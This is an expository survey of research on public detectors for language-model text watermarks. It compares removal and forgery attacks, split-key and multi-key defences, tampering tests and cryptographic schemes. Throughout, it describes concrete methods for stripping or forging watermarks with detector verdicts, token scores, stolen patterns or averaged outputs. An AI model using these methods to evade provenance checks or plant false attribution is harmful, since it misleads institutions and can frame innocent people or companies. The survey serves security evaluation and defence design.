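If a detector returns only a score for the whole text, someone trying to remove the watermark needs about 360 queries to check what each token contributes to a 360-token answer. Strict query limits could therefore make that score hard to exploit.

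### What a yes-or-no verdict adds

A public detector's verdict helps an attacker only by showing when to stop rewriting. In the rephrasing tests, the attacker tried light rewrites first, then heavier ones, and kept the first version the detector didn't flag, using at most five queries per text.

For single-key Gumbel-max, seeing the detector's verdict raised the success rate of rephrasing by 11 percentage points, to 81.4 percent. With 1,000 texts, that difference is too large to be chance. Some of it comes from having several attempts instead of one. But if the attempts had been independent, almost every text would have passed after several tries. The lower rate suggests that the detector kept flagging the same texts, presumably those with the strongest watermarks.

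The verdict also reduced the damage to the text. Milis and colleagues measured damage with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts, on a scale where an unchanged text has a damage of 0. Averaged over the four watermarks, damage from rephrasing fell from 0.054 without a detector to 0.046 with a verdict, and damage from light editing fell from 0.019 to 0.016. Token scores increased the damage to 0.063 for rephrasing and 0.024 for light editing, because the attacker sometimes had to choose less natural words.

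This scale measures how far a text differs from the original, not how much worse it has become. A student who has a chatbot's essay rephrased probably doesn't mind losing the original wording as long as the new version reads well. Small changes matter more to someone who needs to keep particular wording, such as a contract clause or a slogan a client has already approved. Against the single-key Gumbel-max watermark, a verdict was almost no help to that person, since the rise from 1.5 to 1.6 percent is only one text in a thousand.

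### Removal when the provider keeps half the key

With a split key, an attacker has to get past two private tests, one for the combined watermark and one for tampering, without seeing the result of either. The table shows how often attackers succeeded on the same kind of answers, with each test set to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Method | What the attacker saw | Fooled the public detector | Passed both of the provider's tests | Damage |
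|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Nothing | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0.052 |
| Rephrasing | Token scores | 100% | 63.4% | 0.066 |
| Rephrasing, adapted to the tampering test | Token scores | 100% | 98.7% | 0.057 |
| Editing up to 20% of the words | Nothing | 62.5% | 25.6% | 0.032 |
| Editing up to 20% of the words | Verdict | 72.6% | 4.3% | 0.022 |
| Editing up to 20% of the words | Token scores | 99.9% | 2.9% | 0.046 |
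| Editing up to 20% of the words, adapted to the tampering test | Token scores | 99.8% | 30.7% | 0.016 |

(In an appendix, Milis and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the two attacks without a detector, 81.7 and 26.9 percent.)

The public detector can hurt attackers who don't know about the private key. Those with a verdict stopped editing as soon as the public detector cleared the text, when the provider's stronger test could usually still find the watermark. They did much worse than attackers who made all their edits blindly. Attackers with token scores pushed the public score so low that the tampering test caught 97 percent of the edited texts that had got past the first test.

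An attacker who knows about both tests can try to avoid both mistakes. Adapted rephrasing got past the provider in up to 98.7 percent of cases, compared with 80.7 percent for rephrasing without a detector. This cut the share of texts the provider still detected from about 19 percent to as little as about 1 percent, although Milis and colleagues say that adapted rephrasing "slightly exceeds" ordinary paraphrasing.

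Some of that gain came from heavier rewriting. Interpolating between their results for blind rephrasing at different strengths gives a success rate of about 89 percent for a rewrite that did the same damage without a detector. The detector itself therefore probably added about 10 percentage points.

Adapted editing succeeded less often than rephrasing, but it is stronger evidence against a fully transparent detector. It succeeded in 30.7 percent of cases, while blind editing succeeded in 25.6 percent and did twice the damage. When blind editing did about as little damage as adapted editing, it succeeded in less than 7 percent of cases.

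### Whether the added risk is "bounded"

Milis and colleagues conclude that a public detector creates a liability that is "real but bounded by the key split". For rephrasing, the key split limits the liability less than this suggests, because an attacker without a detector already succeeds most of the time and a detector can add little. When the researchers replaced their usual rephrasing model with SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B, two other small open models, blind rephrasing got past the provider in 98.5 and 99.1 percent of cases, respectively. Those rewrites changed the text more, with damage of 0.137 and 0.079, but an attacker who accepts that can do as well without the detector as the best adapted attack did with it.

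Keeping one of the two keys private makes it harder to remove the watermark with light editing. With both keys public, token scores let an attacker remove the watermark from 97.8 percent of texts by editing a tenth of the tokens. With one key private, the same kind of attack got past the provider's detector in 32.4 percent of texts. The adapted version succeeded in 30.7 percent and did less damage to the text.

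That is a large reduction but not a proven limit, so "reduced" would be a safer word than "bounded". Milis and colleagues tried three settings for how far an adapted attacker keeps going past the point where the public detector clears the text. For editing, success rose from 8.8 percent at the first setting to 30.7 percent at the second, then fell to 0.6 percent at the third. The best setting could easily lie between the last two, with a success rate well above 30.7 percent. No theorem rules out a better attack of another kind.

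These figures also assume that somebody runs the provider's private tests. A person checking an email would normally have only the public detector. When attackers changed 5 percent of the words, those with token scores got past that detector 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for blind attackers. The split key protects the provider and its licensed partners from this attack, but not people who have only the public detector.

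The risk is much smaller if the public detector gives only a verdict. Milis and colleagues also tested attackers who allowed for the private tests by continuing to edit after the verdict changed. The most successful of these attackers, who could edit up to 40 percent of the words, got past the provider in 68.4 percent of cases. Attackers who edited the full 40 percent without using the verdict succeeded in 75.3 percent. For the same amount of damage to the text, the verdict still helped slightly. Providers therefore have good reason to host the detector and return only a verdict.

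### Who ran the tests, and on what

Milis did this work as an intern at Meta, and three of the other four authors work there. Those three also helped develop TextSeal, the watermark by Sander and colleagues used in the split-key tests. They have an obvious interest in showing that their design makes public detection safe. But they published the 98.7 percent figure themselves and have promised to release the experiments' code.

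Most of the results come from one model and one set of English questions. Smaller checks on two other models gave similar results, although the numbers varied a good deal. On answers from Gemma-3-4B, blind rephrasing got past the provider in 93.5 percent of cases, and rephrasing with token scores in 86.7 percent. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the figures were 91.7 and 49.7 percent. These attackers hadn't adapted to the tampering test, so the figures probably understate how often an attacker with token scores could succeed.

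The results varied even more between languages. When attackers used token scores to edit up to 20 percent of the words, they evaded the provider's detection in 1.4 percent of English texts and 63.9 percent of Hindi ones. There were only about 70 texts in each language, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The Hindi texts had much weaker watermarks even before the edits. A provider that judged the risk from English tests alone could badly underestimate it in other languages.

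### How well watermarks survive without a detector

The case for making detectors public depends on how easily people can already remove watermarks without access to a detector. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarking schemes under twelve kinds of editing by attackers who had no access to the detectors. The detectors had a false positive rate of 1 percent. In the main test, the SynthID-Text detector recognized 99.8 percent of unedited texts, 49.8 percent after a specialized paraphrasing model had rewritten them, and 23.2 percent after translation into French and back. For Gumbel-max, the rates were 99.6, 56.0 and 66.7 percent.

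A scheme with one fixed green list did better, with 87.7 percent after paraphrasing and 92.1 percent after translation. Its list doesn't depend on the preceding words, so changing one word doesn't affect the color of the next. But when Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase texts once that each detector had recognized, every scheme's detection rate fell below 30 percent.

Newer chatbots seem to remove even more. In *VOW*'s tests, its green-list watermark detector caught fewer than 10 percent of marked texts after GPT-3.5 Turbo or the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna had paraphrased them. No scheme in the comparison stayed reliably detectable. When 30 percent of the eligible words were instead replaced with synonyms, *VOW* and most of the other schemes still caught over 85 percent of the texts, provided they were long enough.

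Anthropic's description fits the second result better than the first. Search Engine Journal quotes the company as writing that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that a complete rewrite "where every word is replaced will". This makes removal sound harder than it is, because a normal paraphrase keeps many of the original words and was usually enough to remove the watermark in these tests.

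Translation is harder to generalize about because its effect varies widely between schemes. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) tested translation alone, translation followed by paraphrasing, and translation back into the original language. It found weaknesses in every current approach, including one designed to work across languages.

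Two smaller studies seem to contradict each other. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report that their attacks on SynthID-Text succeeded on 2 to 14 percent of 100 texts. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) report that paraphrasing removed 98.3 percent of the SynthID-Text watermarks that their detector had found, and all of the green-list ones.

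Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as success. Ng and colleagues required the score to fall below the average for unmarked text, which is far stricter than falling below a detection threshold. Their best success rate against the fixed green list was 23 percent, with a paraphrasing model called Pegasus. But no text that Pegasus rewrote scored above 3.54, so Pegasus removed every watermark by the threshold of 4 that Tamim and Khan used for the same scheme. Translated texts had an average score above 6, so most of them would still have been over that threshold.

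The figures from Tamim and Khan are weak evidence about a detector that works properly, because their detectors recognized only 17 to 30 percent of the marked texts before any paraphrasing. With 30 texts per scheme, that left between five and nine recognized texts, each of which they paraphrased many times. A detector that misses most unedited texts is also likely to miss the rest after small changes.

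An attacker can build a substitute detector even if the official one is kept secret. Liang and colleagues trained a general detector on marked and unmarked samples and used it to guide their editing. For most schemes, the real detector then found the watermark in fewer than 10 percent of the texts. But this attack changed the texts more than paraphrasing did, so it can't replace a real detector for someone who wants to make only a few small edits.

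### Longer texts may change the answer

Nearly all of this evidence is about short texts, and watermarks are easier to detect in longer ones. A paraphrase usually leaves traces of the watermark, and as the text gets longer, these traces add up faster than the random variation does.

Milis and colleagues scored increasing amounts of text that an attacker had rephrased without using a detector. A moderate rewrite went undetected by the provider in 75.2 percent of cases at about 300 tokens, 10.3 percent at 1,500 tokens, and 0.2 percent at 3,000 tokens (roughly 2,250 words). A heavier rewrite still went undetected in 14.8 percent of cases at 3,000 tokens.

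This weakens the claim that removal is already easy. A student who moderately rephrased a term paper and couldn't check the result would probably get caught. With a public detector, the student would see that the first rewrite hadn't worked and could try a heavier one. A detector might therefore help much more with a term paper than with a 360-token answer. Milis and colleagues ran their attacks with a detector on the shorter answers, so their results don't show how much more it would help with a term paper.

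A better paraphrasing model has the opposite effect. If it leaves almost no trace of the watermark, even a long text may not contain enough evidence for detection. Students have access to much stronger models than the small one Milis and colleagues used for most of their tests, so the advantage of the detector on long essays could be modest.

Better watermarks could make a public detector more useful to someone trying to remove them. Aaronson is hopeful about recent work on "semantic watermarking", which puts the pattern in the underlying concepts instead of the individual words. He expects it to make removal a lot harder, though he doubts that any text watermark can be completely foolproof. If ordinary paraphrasing stopped working, people would have more need for a detector to check whether their edits had removed the mark.

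### A test on deployed detectors

The best way to settle this would be to test the detectors companies use, under the limits a public service would have. Milis and colleagues suggest rate limits and a detector that answers at random when a score is close to the threshold, but they leave both to future work. These tests wouldn't require a provider to open its detector to everyone. Independent researchers can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, and approved users of OpenAI's detector receive only a verdict, which is the kind of access that matters most here.

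Researchers could give the same watermarked texts to two groups, let both use a current chatbot, and give only one group a limited number of detector verdicts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70 and 81 percent, they would need about 240 texts per group. If paraphrasing alone already succeeded 95 percent of the time and the verdicts raised this to 97 percent, they would need about 1,500 per group. They should include essays as well as short answers, cover several languages, and have readers judge the quality of the edited texts.

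## How much a public detector helps someone forge the watermark

Forging a watermark creates false evidence of where a text came from, whereas removing one leaves a text that looks like any other unmarked text and so proves little about its origin. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who uses an open model to write a text denying historical events and then adds a company's watermark to it. The company could face legal claims over something its own model would have refused to write.

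Forgery can also hurt people who have never used a chatbot. If somebody added a watermark to a student's essay, the university's detector would flag it. The forger would have to change some of the wording, so this could happen to a shared document or a copy posted online, but not to an essay that only the student has edited. Some experimental watermarks also carry a customer's ID. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, warn that a forger could use these to incriminate a particular customer.

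Once people know that forgery is possible, genuine results become less convincing too. Someone who used the model to write a defamatory article could claim that the watermark was forged, and so could the company.

A forger can edit text that the model wrote, learn the watermark from many of the model's outputs, or write new text using a detector's answers. The first two methods don't require a detector, so they show how much forgery is already possible without one.

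### Changing what a marked text says

Pang and colleagues had a model write a short biography of Alan Turing with a green-list watermark. They then changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his nationality from British to American, and replaced his work in chemistry with work in musicology. The detection score stayed at 5.98, well above the threshold of 4.

The researchers also had GPT-4 change fewer than three words at a time to make watermarked texts inaccurate or reverse their meaning. The detector still identified about 94 percent of the results as watermarked. Of the 100 results the researchers read, 92 were fluent and said something false or the opposite of the original.

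This works because a watermark that survives a few innocent edits also survives a few malicious ones. Suppose someone inserts the word "not" into the 200-token text that scored 260. If the watermark uses the four preceding tokens, the next four tokens get new r values, which lowers the score by about one point on average. The text still scores well above the detector's threshold of 247. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark isn't enough to prove that a text is authentic.

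A public detector gives little help with this kind of forgery, since nearly all the altered texts pass without anyone testing them first. It would mainly help someone who wants to change a lot of words and needs to know how many they can change before the text no longer passes.

One earlier defense makes maliciously altered text test as unmarked. *DualGuard* (2025) argues that this only clears the provider of blame, without identifying the malicious text or tracing its source. Pairing a robust watermark with a fragile one, as mentioned earlier, can do more. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fragile signal at each token depend on all the text before it, so changing one word scrambles that signal in everything that follows. The robust signal depends on only one preceding token and mostly survives.

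In Feng and colleagues' tests, the detector caught between 89.5 and 100 percent of altered texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of intact ones. No single-signal watermark caught more than 23.1 percent, and SynthID-Text caught at most 13 percent. But the researchers altered the texts by replacing 5 or 10 percent of the tokens, or by letting a model change up to 30 percent of the words to reverse the sentiment. Adding a single "not" to the last sentence would leave the fragile signal almost complete, and they leave such late edits to future work. The detector would also report tampering if an honest user corrected a few words near the beginning. The design assumes that both keys stay secret.

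### Learning the watermark from outputs

Forgers can also collect many marked texts and compare them with ordinary writing, counting how often each word follows the same few words. Words that follow them more often in the marked texts are probably the ones the watermark favors. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated this process in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. For less than $50, they could both forge and remove watermarks that experts had considered safe, with an average success rate of over 80 percent.

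A forger needs a lot of marked texts. In one test by Aremu and colleagues, a forger who had studied 100 of them could get the detector to accept harmful text as watermarked at most 9 percent of the time. With 10,000 marked texts, the success rate was 79 percent.

A watermark is also harder to forge when it uses more preceding tokens, because each extra token gives the forger far more combinations to learn. When Milis and colleagues tried to learn their own two-key watermark, they could forge it onto most texts if it used two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3 percent of the time if it used three.

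However, three tokens may not be enough for other watermarks. According to Pang and colleagues, the method of Jovanović and colleagues has worked on a green-list watermark that used four tokens.

Forgers can learn the watermark from outputs alone, so a public detector isn't the main problem. Milis and colleagues found that token scores helped forgers learn faster and fool the public detector more often. But forgers learned only the public half of the watermark from the scores, so they did no better against the provider's full set of tests than forgers who learned from outputs alone. Those forgers learned both halves together, so their public and private scores were balanced and the tampering test didn't detect the forgeries.

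### Steering a new text with the detector's answers

A detector matters most to a forger who starts with unmarked text. Milis and colleagues used 1,000 human answers, averaging about 220 tokens, to Reddit questions like those in their removal tests. The attacker either rephrased an answer or edited a tenth of its tokens, and succeeded if the detector found a watermark. The false positive rate was again 0.1 percent, and the detector used all the keys.

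| Watermark | Method | No detector | Verdict | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | Rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | Editing 10% of tokens | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | Rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | Editing 10% of tokens | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |
| Green lists, one key | Rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
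| Green lists, one key | Editing 10% of tokens | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Green lists, two keys | Rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38.8% |
| Green lists, two keys | Editing 10% of tokens | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

A yes-or-no verdict barely helps a forger, who can only keep rewriting the text and hope for a false positive. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, that takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or 50 days with a limit of 20 queries a day. If the provider set the rate at one in a million, it would take about 137 years.

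A detector's verdicts could be more useful to a forger whose text is already close to the threshold, where changing one word can flip the verdict. The forger could get such a text by editing a watermarked one until the detector only just flags it as watermarked, then use the verdicts to test individual words, much as in the sensitivity attack on images. Milis and colleagues don't report testing this, so their figures apply only to forgers who start from scratch.

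Token scores make forgery much easier. Editing works much better on Gumbel-max than on green lists because one word can add several points to a Gumbel-max score. A 220-token human text scores 220 points on average and needs about 269 to pass as watermarked. If the forger changes 22 tokens, each has to add about 2.2 points, which is often possible. In the green-list test, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so the same text would have about 55 green tokens and need about 76. Each changed token can add only one, so nearly all 22 edits would have to turn a red token green. Rephrasing gives the forger a choice at every token, and the success rate against green lists rises to 78.6 percent.

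Gumbel-max is easier to forge than the 20.8 percent success rate for rephrasing suggests. In a later test against one public key, a forger who picked the token with the largest r^(1/p) at each step, as the provider's sampler does, fooled the detector 95.4 percent of the time. As with removal, giving out a score for the whole text is nearly as risky.

### Forgery when the provider keeps half the key

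With a split key, forged text also has to pass the provider's test of both keys and its tampering test. All attackers in this table could see the public detector's token scores.

| Method | Fooled the public detector | Passed both of the provider's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing by the largest r^(1/p) | 95.4% | 20.4% |
| Editing up to 10% of the words | 56.3% | 18.4% |
| Editing up to 20% of the words | 99.3% | 18.8% |
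| Editing up to 40% of the words | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Editing up to 20%, adapted to the tampering test | 99.9% | 44.7% |

The tampering test caught all of the most heavily edited forgeries because the edits had raised the public score far above the private one. The adapted attacker stopped editing earlier and got 44.7 percent of the forgeries past the provider, while an attacker without a detector got almost none through.

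Rough arithmetic shows why the provider misses so many forgeries. A 220-token human text scores about 220 under each key. The average of the two scores has to reach about 254 to pass the provider's first test, and the tampering test starts to flag texts when the scores differ by around 70. The forger can raise only the public score, so they might aim for 288. If the private score happens to be 230, the average is 259 and the difference is 58, so the text passes both tests. If the private score is 210, the average is only 249 and the text fails the first test. The forger can't see the private score, but it will be above average in about half of all texts.

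Text length makes little difference here, because both limits grow with it at the same rate. By contrast, longer texts help the provider a lot against removal. A provider could make the tampering test more sensitive, but would then wrongly accuse more people.

Milis and colleagues again tried only three settings for how far the adapted attacker overshoots. These succeeded 40.8, 44.7 and 28.8 percent of the time, so an untested setting could do somewhat better than 44.7 percent. Milis and colleagues are right that the provider catches most of these forgeries. But the attacker's success rate still rose from almost zero to 45 percent, a much larger increase than any that a detector gave attackers who removed the watermark by rephrasing.

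The results also varied by language. In a smaller experiment with unadapted edits to up to 20 percent of the words, the share of forgeries that passed both tests ranged from 4.2 percent of 72 texts in Hindi to 35.7 percent of 56 texts in Pashto.

Anyone who relies only on the public detector would accept 99.9 percent of the adapted forgeries. This is a serious problem for the downloadable detector that would suit the patient with the medical summary and the court in the defamation case. Anyone who downloads it can see every token's score, so the court could learn very little from a positive result. A hosted service that returns only a verdict carries far less risk of forgery, but it wouldn't meet the patient's or the court's needs.

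### Tests that recognize a forgery

Providers could also look for signs that someone has learned their watermark. A forger who has often seen "the city council" in marked text may know which words are green after it, but has to guess after a rare phrase. The provider's software can identify the green words after any phrase. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore test whether a text's green words are concentrated in common phrases.

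Genuine text has a pattern of its own, because the watermark has less effect on common phrases, where the model has less choice. To allow for this, the provider has its model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and compares the two versions.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test caught 91 to 100 percent of forgeries when given 3,000 tokens of text, depending on the watermark and the method of forgery. With 500 tokens, it caught only 16 to 62 percent. The provider can combine several texts from one source to reach 3,000 tokens, which might expose a propaganda campaign but won't help with a single defamatory post.

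Only someone with the secret key and the model can run this test, so the court would again depend on the company, which would probably prefer a finding of forgery. The test may also miss forgers who use token scores to guide their text, because they can look up rare phrases as easily as common ones. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that forgers who learn the watermark adaptively could avoid leaving these traces.

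Using several keys makes the watermark harder to learn. Pang and colleagues found that using three keys cut the success rate of learned forgeries from 91 to 13 percent, and using more than seven cut it almost to zero. But someone who repeats a prompt under different keys can average the answers and recover the model's unmarked word choices. This attack removed the watermark 36 percent of the time with three keys and over 97 percent of the time with more than seven.

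Aremu and colleagues pick one key at random for each answer and accept a text as genuine only if exactly one key detects a watermark. A forger who learns from a mixture of answers tends to reproduce several keys' patterns at once, so the forged text fails this test. If each of four keys detects the forged text independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 4p(1 − p)³, which is at most about 42 percent however many samples the forger has collected.

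In experiments, using four keys cut forgers' success rate from 64–87 percent to 15–26 percent when they estimated the watermark's pattern statistically. When they trained a model to imitate watermarked text, it fell from 74 and 82 percent in the two tests to 1 and 6 percent. The detector missed about 3 percent of genuinely watermarked texts.

The 42 percent limit no longer applies if the forger can sort the samples by key. When the researchers told the forger which key had produced each training sample, the forger succeeded 65 percent of the time. Even without that information, forgers who grouped similar samples succeeded 62 percent of the time against a fixed green list. The method also doesn't help with the altered Turing biography, which contains only one key's watermark.

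Aremu and colleagues make the important assumption that the forger has no access to the detector. If a forgery succeeds 20 percent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who makes ten versions has an 89 percent chance that at least one passes. They can't tell which one to publish if the detector is private, but they can check if there is a public yes-or-no detector. Its verdicts are therefore valuable to a forger who has partly learned the watermark, though nearly useless to one who knows nothing about it.

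An innocent user can also trigger several keys by combining passages from different answers, so Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector report "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of accusing anyone of forgery.

### What a signature leaves open

The security of a digital signature doesn't depend on limiting how many samples or queries a forger gets. But in the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, a forger can reuse a short signed opening and write anything after it, as explained earlier.

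Some schemes try to combine a signature with an ordinary watermark, so that the signature reveals changes and the watermark survives them. One of these, Bileve, signs the model's tokens instead of the visible text. When Feng and colleagues ran it, the signature failed on 91.1 percent of unaltered texts, because splitting the finished text into tokens again didn't always produce the same tokens. The signature also covers only the first 44 tokens, while the next 512 carry it.

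Even a perfect signature over every word can mislead people when someone quotes the signed passage inside another text. Suppose a company's model writes 6,000 characters about a council meeting, and somebody pastes them unchanged into an article that accuses the mayor of taking bribes. The detector searches the article, finds a valid signature and returns "yes". Fairoze and colleagues designed the detector to find the signature whatever text surrounds the passage, so that the watermark survives copying. A reader who sees only the result might think the model made the accusation.

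The detector could avoid this mistake by highlighting the characters that the signature covers. But suppose the model wrote a speech in which the villain of a short story tells people to stop taking their medication. Someone could post the speech on its own as the company's medical advice, and the detector would correctly highlight every word. Readers would need to see the prompt to understand what had happened, and the signature doesn't cover the prompt.

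## Whether a watermark can be public, unforgeable and hard to remove at once

Any change to a text should invalidate its digital signature, but a robust watermark should survive edits. If someone inserts the word "not" into a signed article, a court hearing a defamation case would want the signature to fail. A university would want a watermark to survive such a small edit, because a student shouldn't escape detection by changing one word of a chatbot's essay.

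Cryptographers have found two ways around this conflict. A provider can offer two detectors for the same text, one robust and one fragile. Or it can use a single detector that accepts any text close to a genuine one, so that a text counts as a forgery only if it is far from everything the model wrote. Both approaches are proven to work, but only for certain kinds of edits. Another proof shows that no watermark, public or secret, can stop an attacker from removing it if the attacker will accept any text of equal quality.

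### Codes that look random

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) starts from error-correcting codes, which contain patterns that would skew the model's word choices. A pseudorandom code hides these patterns. Its codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key, but someone with the key can recognize a codeword even if part of it is wrong.

The hidden structure consists of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions whose bits should add up to an even number, and the decoding key is the list of these sets. Suppose there are 200 checks of three positions each. A random string passes about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7, while an undamaged codeword passes them all. If one bit in ten is wrong, each check still passes with probability 1/2 + 0.8³/2, or 76 percent. The damaged codeword passes about 151 checks, so the detector easily recognizes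 it.

Short checks tolerate more errors but are easier to discover. A string of 200 bits has only about 1.3 million sets of three positions, so an outsider with enough marked texts could try them all. With ten positions per check, there are about 2 × 10^16 sets. But if one bit in ten is wrong, each ten-position check passes only 55 percent of the time, which is much harder to distinguish from chance than the pass rate of a three-position check.

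Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow slowly with the length of the code. They prove that the codewords look random if a well-studied problem called learning parity with noise is hard enough. The proof doesn't show how long a code has to be in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, attacked the only practical version with realistic settings. They could detect the watermark without the key in about four million operations, which is very little work for a computer.

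To write a codeword into a text, the software can give every token in the vocabulary a random bit, making it a 0-token or a 1-token. At each position, it adds up the model's probabilities for the 1-tokens. If the total is 0.5, it always picks a token whose bit matches the codeword. If the total is 0.3, it always picks a 0-token when the codeword has a 0, but when the codeword has a 1, it picks a 1-token only 60 percent of the time. Since the codeword has as many 1s as 0s on average, the model still produces a 1-token 30 percent of the time, and the text matches the codeword at 80 percent of such positions.

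This keeps the text distortion-free across any realistic number of answers, which Gumbel-max sampling can't guarantee. A version of the code also survives random word deletion if the text has enough entropy and little repetition. It can therefore withstand the emoji trick, even when a user asks the chatbot to scatter the emojis at random.

### Which key is public

Some of these codes are called "public-key" codes, which can be misleading because the public key is for writing codewords, while the key that detects them stays secret. A watermark built this way would let anyone mark a text but only the provider check it, and public detection requires the reverse. Publishing the writing key makes sense for steganography, where many people may want to hide messages that only one person can read.

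Christ and Gunn add an ordinary digital signature so that the public can identify a model's text. The software signs what the model has written so far and uses a pseudorandom code to hide the signature in the text that follows. The provider keeps a robust secret-key detector, Detect. The public gets a program, AttrText, which reads the signature, verifies it with a public key and returns the passage it covers.

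AttrText is deliberately fragile. It recognizes only passages that the model wrote word for word, because a robust version would still attribute an altered biography of Alan Turing to the model.

The scheme has all the desired properties, but no single detector has them all. The university could ask the provider to run Detect on an essay, while the court could run AttrText itself and see exactly which passage the model wrote. If somebody had changed words throughout the article, AttrText would find nothing, and the court would need the provider to run Detect.

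### Accepting text that is close to the original

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) argues that earlier definitions of unforgeability are incompatible with the robustness a useful watermark needs. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) relax the definition so that a text counts as a forgery only if it passes detection and is far from everything the model gave the attacker.

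1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The software computes a property-preserving hash of the block. An ordinary hash changes completely when one bit changes, but this kind lets anyone test whether another block differs in only a few places.
3. The software signs the hash and hides both the hash and the signature in the next block.
4. The detector reads them back, verifies the signature and uses the hash to test whether the earlier block is close enough to the one the provider signed.

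The detector can also use the hash to reconstruct the original block. If someone changed Turing's birth year and nationality, the biography would still pass, but a reader could recover the original and see what had changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that an instructor could recover the text a student had copied and judge whether the student had used AI in a permitted way.

The proofs cover replaced bits, not inserted or deleted ones. An extra word shifts everything after it within its block, and the detector needs at least two consecutive blocks without insertions or deletions to find the watermark. Adding a word to every block would therefore remove it.

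The public version is much less robust than the secret-key one. It hides the hash and signature using Fairoze and colleagues' method, and the share of errors it tolerates shrinks toward zero as the blocks get longer. The secret-key version uses pseudorandom codes and tolerates a fixed share of errors. In both versions, the text has to carry the signature and a hash that grows with block length. A signature alone took about 1,000 tokens in Fairoze and colleagues' tests, so the combined scheme would probably need very long texts.

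### Inserted and deleted words

In most codes, the meaning of a bit depends on its position, so deleting a single word can misalign everything after it. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) avoids this by making each symbol stand for a position in a hidden codeword. Deleting a word then removes one piece of evidence and leaves the rest usable.

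*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares this result with others. The code can survive nearly any share of insertions, deletions and replacements, even if an attacker chooses them. But it needs a large vocabulary, and a fixed share of the tokens must be chosen from a great many alternatives. The entropy of these tokens must be roughly proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 17 bits.

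*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy of typical language models at around one bit per word. The proof by Golowich and Moitra applies to text with far more entropy than models usually produce.

### Attackers who can query the detector

People who oppose public detectors worry that attackers will learn from repeated answers. The original proofs for pseudorandom codes don't address this, because they assume that errors don't depend on other marked texts or on the detector's answers.

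*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) studies attackers who adapt to what they see. To show why this matters, it describes a model that watermarks its answers unless the prompt itself carries the watermark. The watermark survives random edits as well as it would without this exception, but a user can get unmarked text without making any edits by asking for an answer and pasting it back in as a prompt.

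They proved that an earlier watermark withstands such attackers only at very low error rates, and conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code could do better. Alrabiah and colleagues proved this for a slightly modified version of that code. An attacker can study as many codewords as they like, but must change about half of a codeword's bits to hide it from the detector.

They then convert the code into one that is also safe when attackers can query the detector, which lowers the limit on changed bits to a quarter. Within that limit, the detector behaves as if it had a list of every codeword the provider had issued and accepted only strings close to one of them. An attacker who has a codeword can predict the detector's answer by counting their own changes, so they learn nothing from submitting the string.

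This is the best theoretical reply to Li's argument that unlimited access would make a watermark useless. A service that gives yes-or-no answers doesn't have to weaken the watermark, at least against someone who replaces less than a quarter of the codeword. The attacks on existing detectors don't settle the question, because those detectors use watermarks without this guarantee and the most successful attackers could see scores.

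The proof doesn't cover a public detector that reveals a score, such as how many parity checks a text passed. The decoding key also has to stay secret. Alrabiah and colleagues consider attackers who have the public key for writing codewords, but not attackers who have downloaded the detector.

A marked text also differs from its codeword wherever the model had too little choice, and the attacker doesn't know where those places are. By testing changes to a text that is close to the limit, they might learn which words match the codeword and edit only those. The proof still guarantees a minimum number of changes, but the detector's answers could help an attacker get closer to that minimum. Lin and colleagues say these differences also weaken the protection against forgery, because a text unlike any the model wrote could still be close to a codeword.

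Cohen and colleagues point out that publishing the checking key for the signature scheme by Fairoze and colleagues doesn't reduce the scheme's proved robustness. But that guarantee only covers texts with a long untouched stretch, so an attacker has little to gain from the key anyway.

### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text significantly worse. The paper proves that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold.

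- The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and a text, they can tell whether the text is at least as good an answer as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. By repeating such changes, they can get from one good answer to any other in a manageable number of steps.

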